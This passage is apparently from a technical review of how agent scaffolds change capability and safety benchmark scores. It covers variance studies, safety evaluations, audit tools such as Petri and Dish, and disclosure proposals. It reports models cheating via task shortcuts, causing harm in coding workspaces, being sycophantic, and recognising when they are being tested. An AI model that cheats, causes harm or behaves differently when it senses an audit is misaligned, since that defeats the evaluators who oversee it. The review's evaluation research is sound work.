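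The reversals are less certain than their statistical significance suggests. With GPT-4o, epam-ai-run solved 26% of the issues and Agentless solved 38% or 39%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, epam-ai-run led by an average of only about a dozen issues out of 500, according to the reported figures. That average covers the three submissions mentioned earlier, which differed by up to 116 issues. If the team had submitted only the weakest one, Agentless would have led with both models. The test by Liu and colleagues resampled the issues but couldn't account for this variation between submissions.

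On both leaderboards, Bulut's test rejected the hypothesis that model and scaffold effects simply add, because removing the pair term made the fit significantly worse. The term explained little of the variation, however, and it also absorbs unrecorded differences, such as a new version of a scaffold, and random variation between runs. When Bulut predicted resubmissions of pairs already in the data, the 95% intervals contained the true ability only 58% of the time, so some of the pair term isn't interaction.

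Predicting scores for new pairings of model and scaffold gives a more practical measure. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut's predictions missed by 7.4 points on average when the model and scaffold had each appeared in other runs but never together. The average score of the model's other runs missed by 7.2, so knowing the scaffold didn't help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, knowing the scaffold reduced the average error from 4.9 points to 4.1. Errors of this size are acceptable for a rough estimate but too large for ranking the leading agents.

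Estimates for individual scaffolds need even more caution. In the combined data of Ge and colleagues, 46 of 72 scaffolds appear only once, and these tend to get high ratings if they were paired with a strong model. Claude Code ranked 65th. That rank has some support, because Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but it rests on one benchmark. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding separate model and scaffold effects may stop working as companies train more models alongside their own scaffolds, which would make the existing data a poor guide to newer pairings.

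### Scientific and medical tasks

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, report one of the smallest scaffold effects. They used their evaluation framework, Corral, to run GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds. The tasks came from eight scientific domains and included identifying unknown ions, planning chemical syntheses and operating an atomic force microscope. Of the variation their statistical model explained, 41.4% came from the models' reasoning ability, 30.1% from the domain and scope of the task, and 1.5% from the scaffold.

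The two scaffolds had the same tools and differed only in how the model called them. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, and in the other it made the same calls through the structured format of the provider's API. The models were more than a year apart in age and differed widely in ability. Both the design and the result were almost the reverse of those of Zhang and colleagues.

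The 41.4% is also a different kind of figure from Bulut's. It comes from separate test questions that measured each model's reasoning in each domain, so it reflects differences between domains as well as between models. The scaffold enters the statistical model as one average effect, so a scaffold that helped one model and hurt another could appear to make no difference.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the weaknesses they found in how agents reason, such as ignoring evidence. Their support for this is thin, because the scaffolds they compared were two versions of a simple loop. They also tried a stronger intervention, giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to help with building a machine-learning pipeline, but in the domains that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when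 given almost the whole solution. This suggests that a good start isn't enough on such tasks, but a scaffold can also check an agent's work or make it test a hypothesis, and the experiment didn't try either.

The medical study by Wang and colleagues had a more balanced design. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. Each pairing attempted each of 107 tasks three times, for 8,025 runs in total. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. The repeated runs let them separate the interaction from noise, whereas Bulut's pair term combines the two.

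The ratio also depends on which models are included. On questions about long patient histories, Wang and colleagues found that the average variance across scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance across models. When they recalculated the ratio for only three of the five models, with the same scaffolds and questions and no new runs, it rose to 1.45. The scaffold then appeared to matter more than the model.

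Much of the scaffold's effect came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds using five models on two kinds of task. In nine of the ten combinations, the scaffolds differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on questions that every scaffold had answered. With one Qwen model, the ZeroClaw scaffold reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. A longer limit might have reduced the scaffold's share.

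### Which share matters for a ranking

A variance share depends on the models, scaffolds and tasks included. Bulut's SWE-bench data cover submissions from October 2023 to September 2026, with scores from 0.4% to 79.2%. The model is bound to matter a great deal over such a wide range. Someone choosing between this year's leading models faces a much narrower range, closer to the one in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

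The audit by Liu and colleagues found that the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified were within 8.8 points of one another, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores varied by 29.8 points across nine scaffolds. Their test couldn't distinguish any of the thirty entries from the next one down. A model can account for most of the variation across a whole leaderboard while the scaffold accounts for much of the difference near the top.

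A large scaffold share doesn't necessarily make a ranking of models unreliable, since only the interaction can reorder them. Hardy and colleagues express this in a formula for the reliability of a model ranking, which runs from 0 to 1. With a very large number of tasks and *k* scaffolds, it becomes:

reliability = *V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(interaction) / *k*)

As a rough illustration, Bulut's Terminal-Bench variances are 2.40 for models and 0.10 for model-scaffold pairs. If all the pair variance came from interaction between model and scaffold, a ranking from one scaffold would have a reliability of 2.40 / 2.50, or 0.96. The variance of the scaffolds themselves doesn't enter this calculation. For a group of leading models whose abilities had a variance of only 0.10, the reliability would be 0.5, and testing them in four scaffolds would raise it to 0.8.

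Hardy and colleagues estimated reliability for nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For ranking pairs of model and scaffold, it was between 0.94 and 0.99. For ranking the models themselves, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. The lowest figure was for Online Mind2Web, the web-navigation test on which Claude and OpenAI models had scored higher with different scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised that figure only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. When Hardy and colleagues pooled all nine benchmarks, they couldn't tell whether scores varied more across models or across scaffolds.

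## Scaffold effects on safety benchmarks

The scores discussed so far measure whether an agent completes a task, while safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves, for example whether it shows bias, cheats or helps with a harmful request. A scaffold could affect a safety score by changing how often the model behaves unsafely, how the test presents and scores that behaviour, or whether the model treats the situation as a test.

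### Four benchmarks, with and without a scaffold

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 2,617 questions to six models in four configurations, for 62,808 evaluations:

- **Direct:** one call to the model, with no scaffold.
- **ReAct:** a loop of up to five steps, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt.
- **Multi-agent:** the model answers, a second copy criticises the answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once.
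- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A set of sycophancy questions tests whether the model sides with a user's stated opinion. XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one benchmark, test whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound harmful. A language model judged the refusals, and a program extracted the answers to the other three benchmarks, which are multiple choice.

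The final analysis covers 60,112 evaluations. Most of the excluded evaluations were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

Gringras pre-registered hypotheses about whether scaffolds change safety scores, whether the change depends on the model or the benchmark, and whether it grows with the scaffold's complexity. The analysis used a logistic regression much like Starace's, with terms for scaffold, model and benchmark. Gringras also planned an equivalence test like Liu and Han's, with a preset margin of 2 points.

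| Change from direct calls (points) | Direct score (%) | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8 | −0.2 | −7.6 | about −8 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | +0.9 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5 | about −5 | under 2 either way | +8.4 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| All four | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

(The −7.6 combines Gringras's figures for two kinds of BBQ question, and the −5 follows from the totals.)

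On average across the four benchmarks, the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds passed the equivalence test, but map-reduce clearly failed it, with one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Complexity alone doesn't explain the drop, because scores were nearly the same across the first three configurations and fell only with map-reduce.

Starace summarises the study as finding that scaffold effects are small once the evaluation format is held constant. That is true of the average, in which some gains and losses cancel out. The multi-agent scaffold kept the questions intact and still lost 7.6 points on BBQ, but gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset this. The loss came from questions whose answer is in the passage, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A critic looking for bias probably pushed the models towards saying that the answer couldn't be determined. It is debatable whether that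 makes them less safe, since they became too cautious rather than more prejudiced.

A follow-up experiment supports this explanation by showing that the wording of the review mattered more than the number of calls. Gringras made the same four calls each time and changed only how insistently the prompts asked for a check. The most insistent bias check lowered BBQ scores for all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2, while the mildest check changed no score by more than 4 points.

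The ReAct result is also weaker evidence than it looks. The scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, which happened in 24% of the runs with records. The rest were single calls with a longer prompt, so it isn't surprising that they scored much like direct calls. Inspect's `react()` with a shell is a very different agent.

### Models that moved in opposite directions

The effect of a scaffold depended strongly on the model. Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by about 15 points for both Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, but changed it by less than a point for Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The sharpest contrast was on sycophancy:

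| Answers that resisted the user's opinion (%) | Direct | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 |

The average change was 0.4 points, from which a developer using Opus or Llama would learn almost nothing. The range of scores also narrowed from 38 points to 16. Map-reduce may have made the answers depend less on the model, in which case Llama's gain isn't a sign of firmer principles.

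Part of the explanation may be the information that reached the workers. For about half the questions, Opus wrote sub-questions that mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Llama did this about half as often. Opus resisted the user in only 18.7% of the cases where it mentioned such details, compared with 46.0% of the others. But the two groups contained different questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the mentions caused the agreement.

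Gringras also calculates that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. Benchmarks with pass rates of 34% and 91% differ mainly because they measure different things, so this comparison is a poor guide to how much scaffolds matter. The reliability of a safety ranking averaged over the benchmarks was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to establish whether such a ranking is useful.

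### When the question loses its options

Suppose a BBQ passage mentions Robert and Margaret but gives no clue about which of them struggles with computers. The question asks which one does, and the options are Robert, Margaret and "not answerable". With a direct call, the model can choose "not answerable". In map-reduce, a worker might receive only the sub-question "How good is each person with computers?", without the answer options, and speculate. The final call has the original options, but it also has the worker's guess and may pick a name, which the benchmark records as a biased answer.

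Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option labels in half of the original prompts but in at most 4% of the prompts to any worker. Gringras then restored the options in every worker's prompt and tested five models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Safe answers (of 200) | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
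| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

In total, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The missing options therefore seem to explain much of the loss, though not Llama's. The restored version also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped by itself. On an early project page, Gringras attributed 40–89% of the loss to the disrupted format "rather than genuine alignment failure". The October 2026 revision says the data can't separate the two.

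In a separate experiment, five models answered the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA. A language model scored the open answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so these gaps may partly reflect differences in scoring.

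A scaffold that gave the full question to three workers and combined their answers scored almost the same as direct calls within each format. With options, both got 772 of 1,100 answers right. Without options, the scaffold got 837 right and direct calls got 843. This is the clearest support for Starace's summary, but the scaffold did little more than ask the same question three times.

The question format may change which model looks safer. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57% and Opus 42% with multiple-choice options, and GPT-5.2 scored 60% and Opus 75% without them. However, Opus was ahead on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions, so GPT-5.2's lead may reflect which 70 questions were chosen.

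### Scaffolds that mislead the scorer

A scaffold can also change the style of an answer in ways that cause scoring errors. Gringras first scored refusals by searching for keywords, which tends to misclassify the long reasoning that scaffolds produce. When a language model was used as the judge instead, four of five exploratory findings changed substantially. One apparent effect on DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests went from −14.2 points to +3.6.

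In a side test of commercial frameworks, the scoring program looked for a capital letter standing alone, so it recorded an answer that began "I can determine that" as option I. Agents built with the OpenAI Agents SDK wrote long answers, while those built with CrewAI usually wrote one letter. As a result, CrewAI appeared 48 points better on a test of factual knowledge. Fixing the bug cut the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, after the planned statistical checks had missed it.

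Failed runs cause a similar problem for agents that take actions. *SABER* (2026) tests coding agents for harmful operations in project workspaces. It compares a ReAct loop with two other scaffolds, LangGraph and Pi, on the same 100 tasks.

| Average over models (%) | ReAct | LangGraph | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent was incapable of the task | 11.3 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
| Harm rate among the other runs | 70.5 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
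| Safe outcomes among all runs | 26.2 | 25.5 | 26.0 |

Across all runs, the harm rate fell from about 63% with ReAct to about 53% with LangGraph and Pi. The share of safe outcomes hardly changed, so the drop came mostly from agents becoming less capable rather than more careful. Reported alone, the lower harm rate could be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

### Whether agents behave differently

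Other tests of agents with tools give mixed results. *BAITBENCH* (2026) leaves optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents cheat. GPT-5.4 cheated in 50.9% of runs in its native scaffold and 58.0% in OpenCode, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 71.1% in its native scaffold to 67.0% in OpenCode. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only about 100 matched runs per model, the test could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

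A scaffold that gets more done may also give the model more chances to do harm. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), Codex completed more work than OpenClaw but was less safe, because GPT-5.4 took substantially more actions in Codex. Claude Code completed more work than OpenClaw and was also safer.

*OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gives agents risky third-party skills. Agents in Claude Code explicitly ended the risky workflow in 38.4% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.7% with Opus 4.6, while agents in Codex and Gemini CLI almost never did. The study attributes this difference to constraints in the scaffolds, but both Claude Code figures come from Claude models, so the model may explain part of it.

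*V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that weaker coding models cause harm in every scaffold, while a stronger model may cause harm on a task in one scaffold but not in another. This difference could be a real interaction between model and scaffold or just variation between reruns, which is larger for a model that causes harm about half the time than for one that nearly always does.

### Audits inside Claude Code and Codex

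Nobody seems to have published a safety audit that ran the same scenarios in `react()` and in a product agent connected through Inspect's bridge. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, uses `basic_agent()` as a uniform scaffold, but to compare models rather than scaffolds. The closest test of a product scaffold's effect uses Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates the user and the computer for the model under test. A third model scores the conversation.

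An extension called Dish runs the model under test inside Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, using the Inspect SWE package. According to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the model gets the product's own system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor still invents most tool results, such as the contents of a file the model asks to read. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the auditor can also rewrite details the scaffold adds, such as the working directory, when they contradict the test scenario.

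*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) compared Dish with ordinary Petri on 12 coding scenarios and 12 rephrased versions of them. It measured realism by showing the model under test one audit and one real conversation and asking which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time.

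| Audit judged more realistic (%) | Ordinary Petri | Dish |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 21 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 | 3 |

Only the gains for Sonnet and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, and all five models could still usually pick out the audit. The models also said they suspected a test about as often in Dish as in ordinary Petri. What the auditor wrote seems to matter more. When Ahlqvist and colleagues also had the auditor revise each action to make it more realistic, the suspicion score for Opus 4.7 fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a low score doesn't prove that a model was fooled, because it can suspect a test without saying so.

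In Dish, scores for concerning behaviour, on the same scale, changed only slightly for most models. They rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Gemini and fell a little for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With so few scenarios, it is hard to know whether any of these changes are real. Each model also ran only in its own company's scaffold, so the experiment can't show whether Claude would behave differently in Codex.

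Making an audit more realistic doesn't necessarily change how models behave. In research that Anthropic published, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the realism rate in audits for cheating from 4.6% to 32.8%, but didn't significantly change how often models cheated.

An audit can also be realistic without a product scaffold. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cut real Claude Code sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them, with only a short imitation of Claude Code's prompt. A judge preferred these audits to other real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the sessions they continued. When the auditor built the same scenarios from scratch, the rate was 29%. In 900 continued audits, no model stated outright that it was being tested, and five seemed unsure.

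## Shared reference scaffolds and disclosure rules

Scores from different scaffolds aren't directly comparable, whether the test measures capability or safety. Teams can all run their models in the same reference scaffold, or each can publish the details of its own so that readers can at least find the differences.

### Scaffolds in common use

mini-SWE-agent, the bash-only scaffold described earlier, is deliberately minimal. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, put it at about 100 lines of code. In the version that Liu and Han ran, the scaffold kept only the beginning and end of very long command outputs, and a run stopped when the history no longer fitted the model's context window. mini-SWE-agent accounts for 39 of the 166 SWE-bench Verified runs that Bulut analysed.

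Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a reference scaffold, Terminus 2, which the benchmark's authors used to run many models. Other teams can submit results from any scaffold. Liu and Han used the evaluation harness Harbor, whose documentation covers Terminus 2. In their study, Harbor started a new container for each attempt and ran the benchmark's tests after the agent exited. Using Harbor therefore standardises the container and the scoring, and using Terminus 2 with it also standardises the scaffold.

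Ge and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro data in which every model ran on the same scaffold, so the data can't show how much the scaffold matters. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for the same benchmark, where adding a search subagent called WarpGrep raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They treat this as an interaction between model and scaffold, but gains that differ by at most 0.1 points can't overturn a lead larger than that. Unless the two models were almost exactly tied, the reversal probably came from giving the subagent to only one of them, which a common scaffold would prevent.

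Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025) says a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is "usually enough" for comparing models. Customising the scaffold for each model "risks hill-climbing on the evaluation" (adjusting the scaffold until the test score rises) and makes the models harder to compare. To find out what the best systems can do, the paper recommends using leading products such as Claude Code. Government AI institutes give similar guidance.

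### How closely reference scores track ability

A ranking from one scaffold is more useful if it also holds in others. Ge and colleagues checked for this agreement on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by estimating each model's ability from its Terminus 2 run alone and then from its runs in all scaffolds. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.974.

That figure is partly circular, because both sets of data include the Terminus 2 runs. Models had run in about three scaffolds on average, so roughly a third of the evidence about a model's general ability came from the Terminus 2 run it was compared with. Bulut then removed every Terminus 2 run and estimated ability from the other scaffolds alone. The correlation was still 0.95 for the 25 models that had run in both Terminus 2 and other scaffolds, so most of the agreement does not come from the overlap.

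However, like the earlier reliability figures, this result depends on how widely the models differ in ability. In a group with a tenth of this leaderboard's variance and errors of the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.7.

### Models trained in one scaffold

A reference scaffold may favour models trained on a similar one. Developers often fine-tune open models on records of successful agent runs, and most public collections of these records come from one scaffold, OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues compared four fine-tuned models in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. A model from Nebius scored 49.7% in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent.

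| Issues solved (%) | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius's fine-tuned model | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Gain | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |

The training helped in every scaffold, but the gain was almost four times as large in OpenHands as in mini-SWE-agent. How effective the training looked would depend largely on which reference scaffold a researcher chose.

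The OpenHands scores in the table are published figures, not Thangarajah and colleagues' own runs, so other differences in set-up may have widened the gap. Models without this fine-tuning also score lower when the scaffold changes. Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, losing 72% of its score, while the Nebius model lost 59%. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gap to fine-tuning because scores vary by fewer points in models without it, but a model that starts at 29% has fewer points to lose.

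Another of their experiments gives better evidence, because they ran every condition themselves. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs from Claude Code, then tested it in Claude Code and in two scaffolds it had not been trained on.

| Issues solved (%) | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 46.0 | 35.4 |
| After training | 52.8 | 47.6 | 39.2 |
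| Gain | +10.0 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

The gain in Claude Code was 8.4 points larger than in OpenCode and 6.2 points larger than in mini-SWE-agent. With one run per cell, chance could plausibly produce a difference of about 6 points, so the first difference is fairly convincing and the second is borderline. The training also changed the model's best scaffold from OpenCode to Claude Code.

Thangarajah and colleagues recommend reporting results from at least one scaffold outside a model's training data. Evaluators of closed models rarely know which scaffolds were in the training data, but they can check whether a model does unusually well in its maker's scaffold, as Liu and Han did with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model solved 21 of their 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's command-line scaffold and between 19 and 23 in each of the other three scaffolds. These results show no sign of an advantage in DeepSeek's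 scaffold, although 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate one.

### Limits of a minimal scaffold

Because mini-SWE-agent never shortens the conversation history, it restricts some models more than others. In the first of Liu and Han's runs on the hard tasks, Qwen3.8-27B failed 11 of the 45 because the conversation outgrew its 131,000-token window. This happened to Qwen once in Claude Code, and never to the DeepSeek, GLM and HY4 models in mini-SWE-agent. The overflows may have lowered Qwen's score only slightly, since its scores in the two scaffolds were close, but they could matter more on longer tasks.

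A model can also score much lower in a standard scaffold than in its vendor's own. Zhang and colleagues collected reports that Grok 4 solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72–75% in a scaffold from its maker, xAI. The reports come from different organisations, so other differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. But on Liu and Han's hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code. Reference scores may therefore understate some models' performance much more than others'.

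### Version drift

A shared scaffold stops being the same scaffold when its code changes. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted releases of five open-source scaffolds, which ranged from 1.5 a week for OpenHands CLI to 18 a week for OpenCode. These counts apparently include test builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but only a little over 40 seem to have been regular ones, which is still more than one a week.

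They then ran the same model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two runs per release. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

Much of the 16-point range is probably due to chance. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for a release's average score. Thirty-five identical releases would typically span about 10 points. The rest of the range suggests that some releases did differ. The experiment can't rule out a slow improvement, partly because every attempt had a ten-minute limit and later releases took more steps.

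A single update can affect results even when there is no trend across versions. Ben Sghaier and colleagues had to exclude version 0.0.11 because a bug had removed most of the model's tools. Versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5 came out a day apart and both solved 26% of tasks, but the newer one used 52% more tokens, which could lower its score under a tight budget.

Other updates seem harmless. Liu and Han found that a year-old release of Claude Code left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual score on the hard set. On CORE-Bench, though, a Codex update apparently lowered GPT-5.1's score by a large amount. Since nobody can tell in advance which updates will matter, Ben Sghaier and colleagues advise researchers to report the scaffold's version and control for it.

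The maintainers of a reference scaffold could freeze one version, but its prompts and tools may suit newer models less and less. If they update it, they can run several older models with both versions. They can then apply a fixed correction to the older results if all the scores change by about the same amount; otherwise, they need to rerun the older models.

### The Harness Card

Disclosure rules let each team keep its own scaffold. Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a Harness Card, which describes the scaffold and its surroundings in seven layers. The table shows a card with example settings for the capture-the-flag task in Claude Code, connected through Inspect's bridge. The last column shows whether a reader could recover each entry from the model calls in Inspect's log.

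| Layer | What the card asks for | Entry for this run | In the logged model calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker container, no network, one-hour limit | No |
| Tool | Tools, descriptions, error handling | Claude Code's own tools, without web search | Yes, apart from hidden retries |
| Context | Window size, compaction, retrieval, memory | Claude Code's default compaction | Partly: the history gets shorter, but the rule isn't stated |
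| Scheduling | Loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation | Runs until Claude Code exits; one scored attempt; up to three retries after a refusal; subagents allowed | Partly: subagents' calls appear, but not the limits |
| Observability | What the records contain | Every model call; command output only as Claude Code returns it | Yes |
| Verification | Checks on the work and the answer | The scorer looks for the flag in the final answer | No; Inspect records the score separately |
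| Governance | Permissions, secrets, human approval | Permission prompts off, no approval rules, API key outside the sandbox | No |

A reader would need the task's code and the options passed to `claude_code()` to confirm most of the other entries.

The card's minimum fields don't include the scaffold's version, its system prompt or the model's reasoning effort. For a bridged run, a researcher should add these, plus the versions of Inspect and Inspect SWE and any bridge defaults they changed. Zhang and colleagues' own example also omits network access, although the card has a field for it and access can let agents look up the answers.

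Even an accurate card entry can mislead readers about how a model was run. For the Qwen models, Liu and Han set Claude Code's compaction window to 110,000 tokens, but compaction typically began at about 78,000. For GLM-5.3-Flash, they kept the default, and compaction began at about 168,000. A card that listed only "automatic compaction" would hide this difference. Claude Code also sent the Qwen models a reasoning-effort setting, which a card copied from the configuration would have included even though the server ignored it.

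Public leaderboards often collect much less than this. Submissions to SWE-bench Verified don't use a standard format to name their models and scaffolds, and Bulut found that 34 of the 166 runs didn't disclose the model. Bulut asks leaderboards to record, in a fixed format, the model, the scaffold's version and the number of attempts allowed. Teams would find this much easier to complete than a seven-layer card, but it would leave out tools and network access.

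Neither list covers how a team chose its scaffold, so even a perfect card could describe a scaffold that scored best by luck among the many a team tried. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone "may not address adversarial harness selection". Requiring teams to list every scaffold they tried would help, though outsiders would have trouble checking the list.

### Two models in two scaffolds

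Two completed cards can show how two scaffolds differ, but not how much those differences change the score. Measuring the effect requires the two-by-two grid of models and scaffolds that Zhang and colleagues propose. The scaffolds must differ in something likely to matter, such as compaction, tool descriptions or error recovery, while researchers keep the task order, environment, scoring, API settings and stopping rules constant. Stopping rules are hard to keep constant across finished products because they are part of the scaffold, and the card lists them that way.

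Thangarajah and colleagues report such a grid for Qwen3-Coder before and after training, in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent. The trained model led by 10.0 points in Claude Code and by 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent. The interaction between model and scaffold is therefore 6.2 points, and the ranking is the same in both scaffolds.

Besides the variances described earlier and a count of reversals, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting partial eta-squared:

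η² = SS(interaction) / (SS(interaction) + SS(error))

Each SS is a sum of squares, a measure of variation. η² depends heavily on what counts as one observation. Suppose five runs per cell produced the same four averages, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If each run's score is one observation, the interaction term is 5 × 6.2² / 4, or about 48, the error term is about 36, and η² is 0.57. If each attempt at a task is one observation, η² is about 0.001, because single passes and failures vary far more than averages do. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which to use. Reporting the interaction in percentage points, with an interval, would make it easier to interpret and to compare across studies.

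The five runs per cell would also settle whether the 6.2 points reflect a real effect, since chance alone would then rarely produce more than 2.7 points. Those runs would require 10,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified.

For a whole leaderboard, Bulut suggests that maintainers run every new model in a reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. With 20 models and 10 scaffolds, running all 20 models in the reference scaffold and three of them in the other nine takes 47 pairings, compared with 200 for a full grid. This design would miss any interaction that affects only the other 17 models, so someone who plans to use one of those in a particular scaffold would still have to test that pairing.
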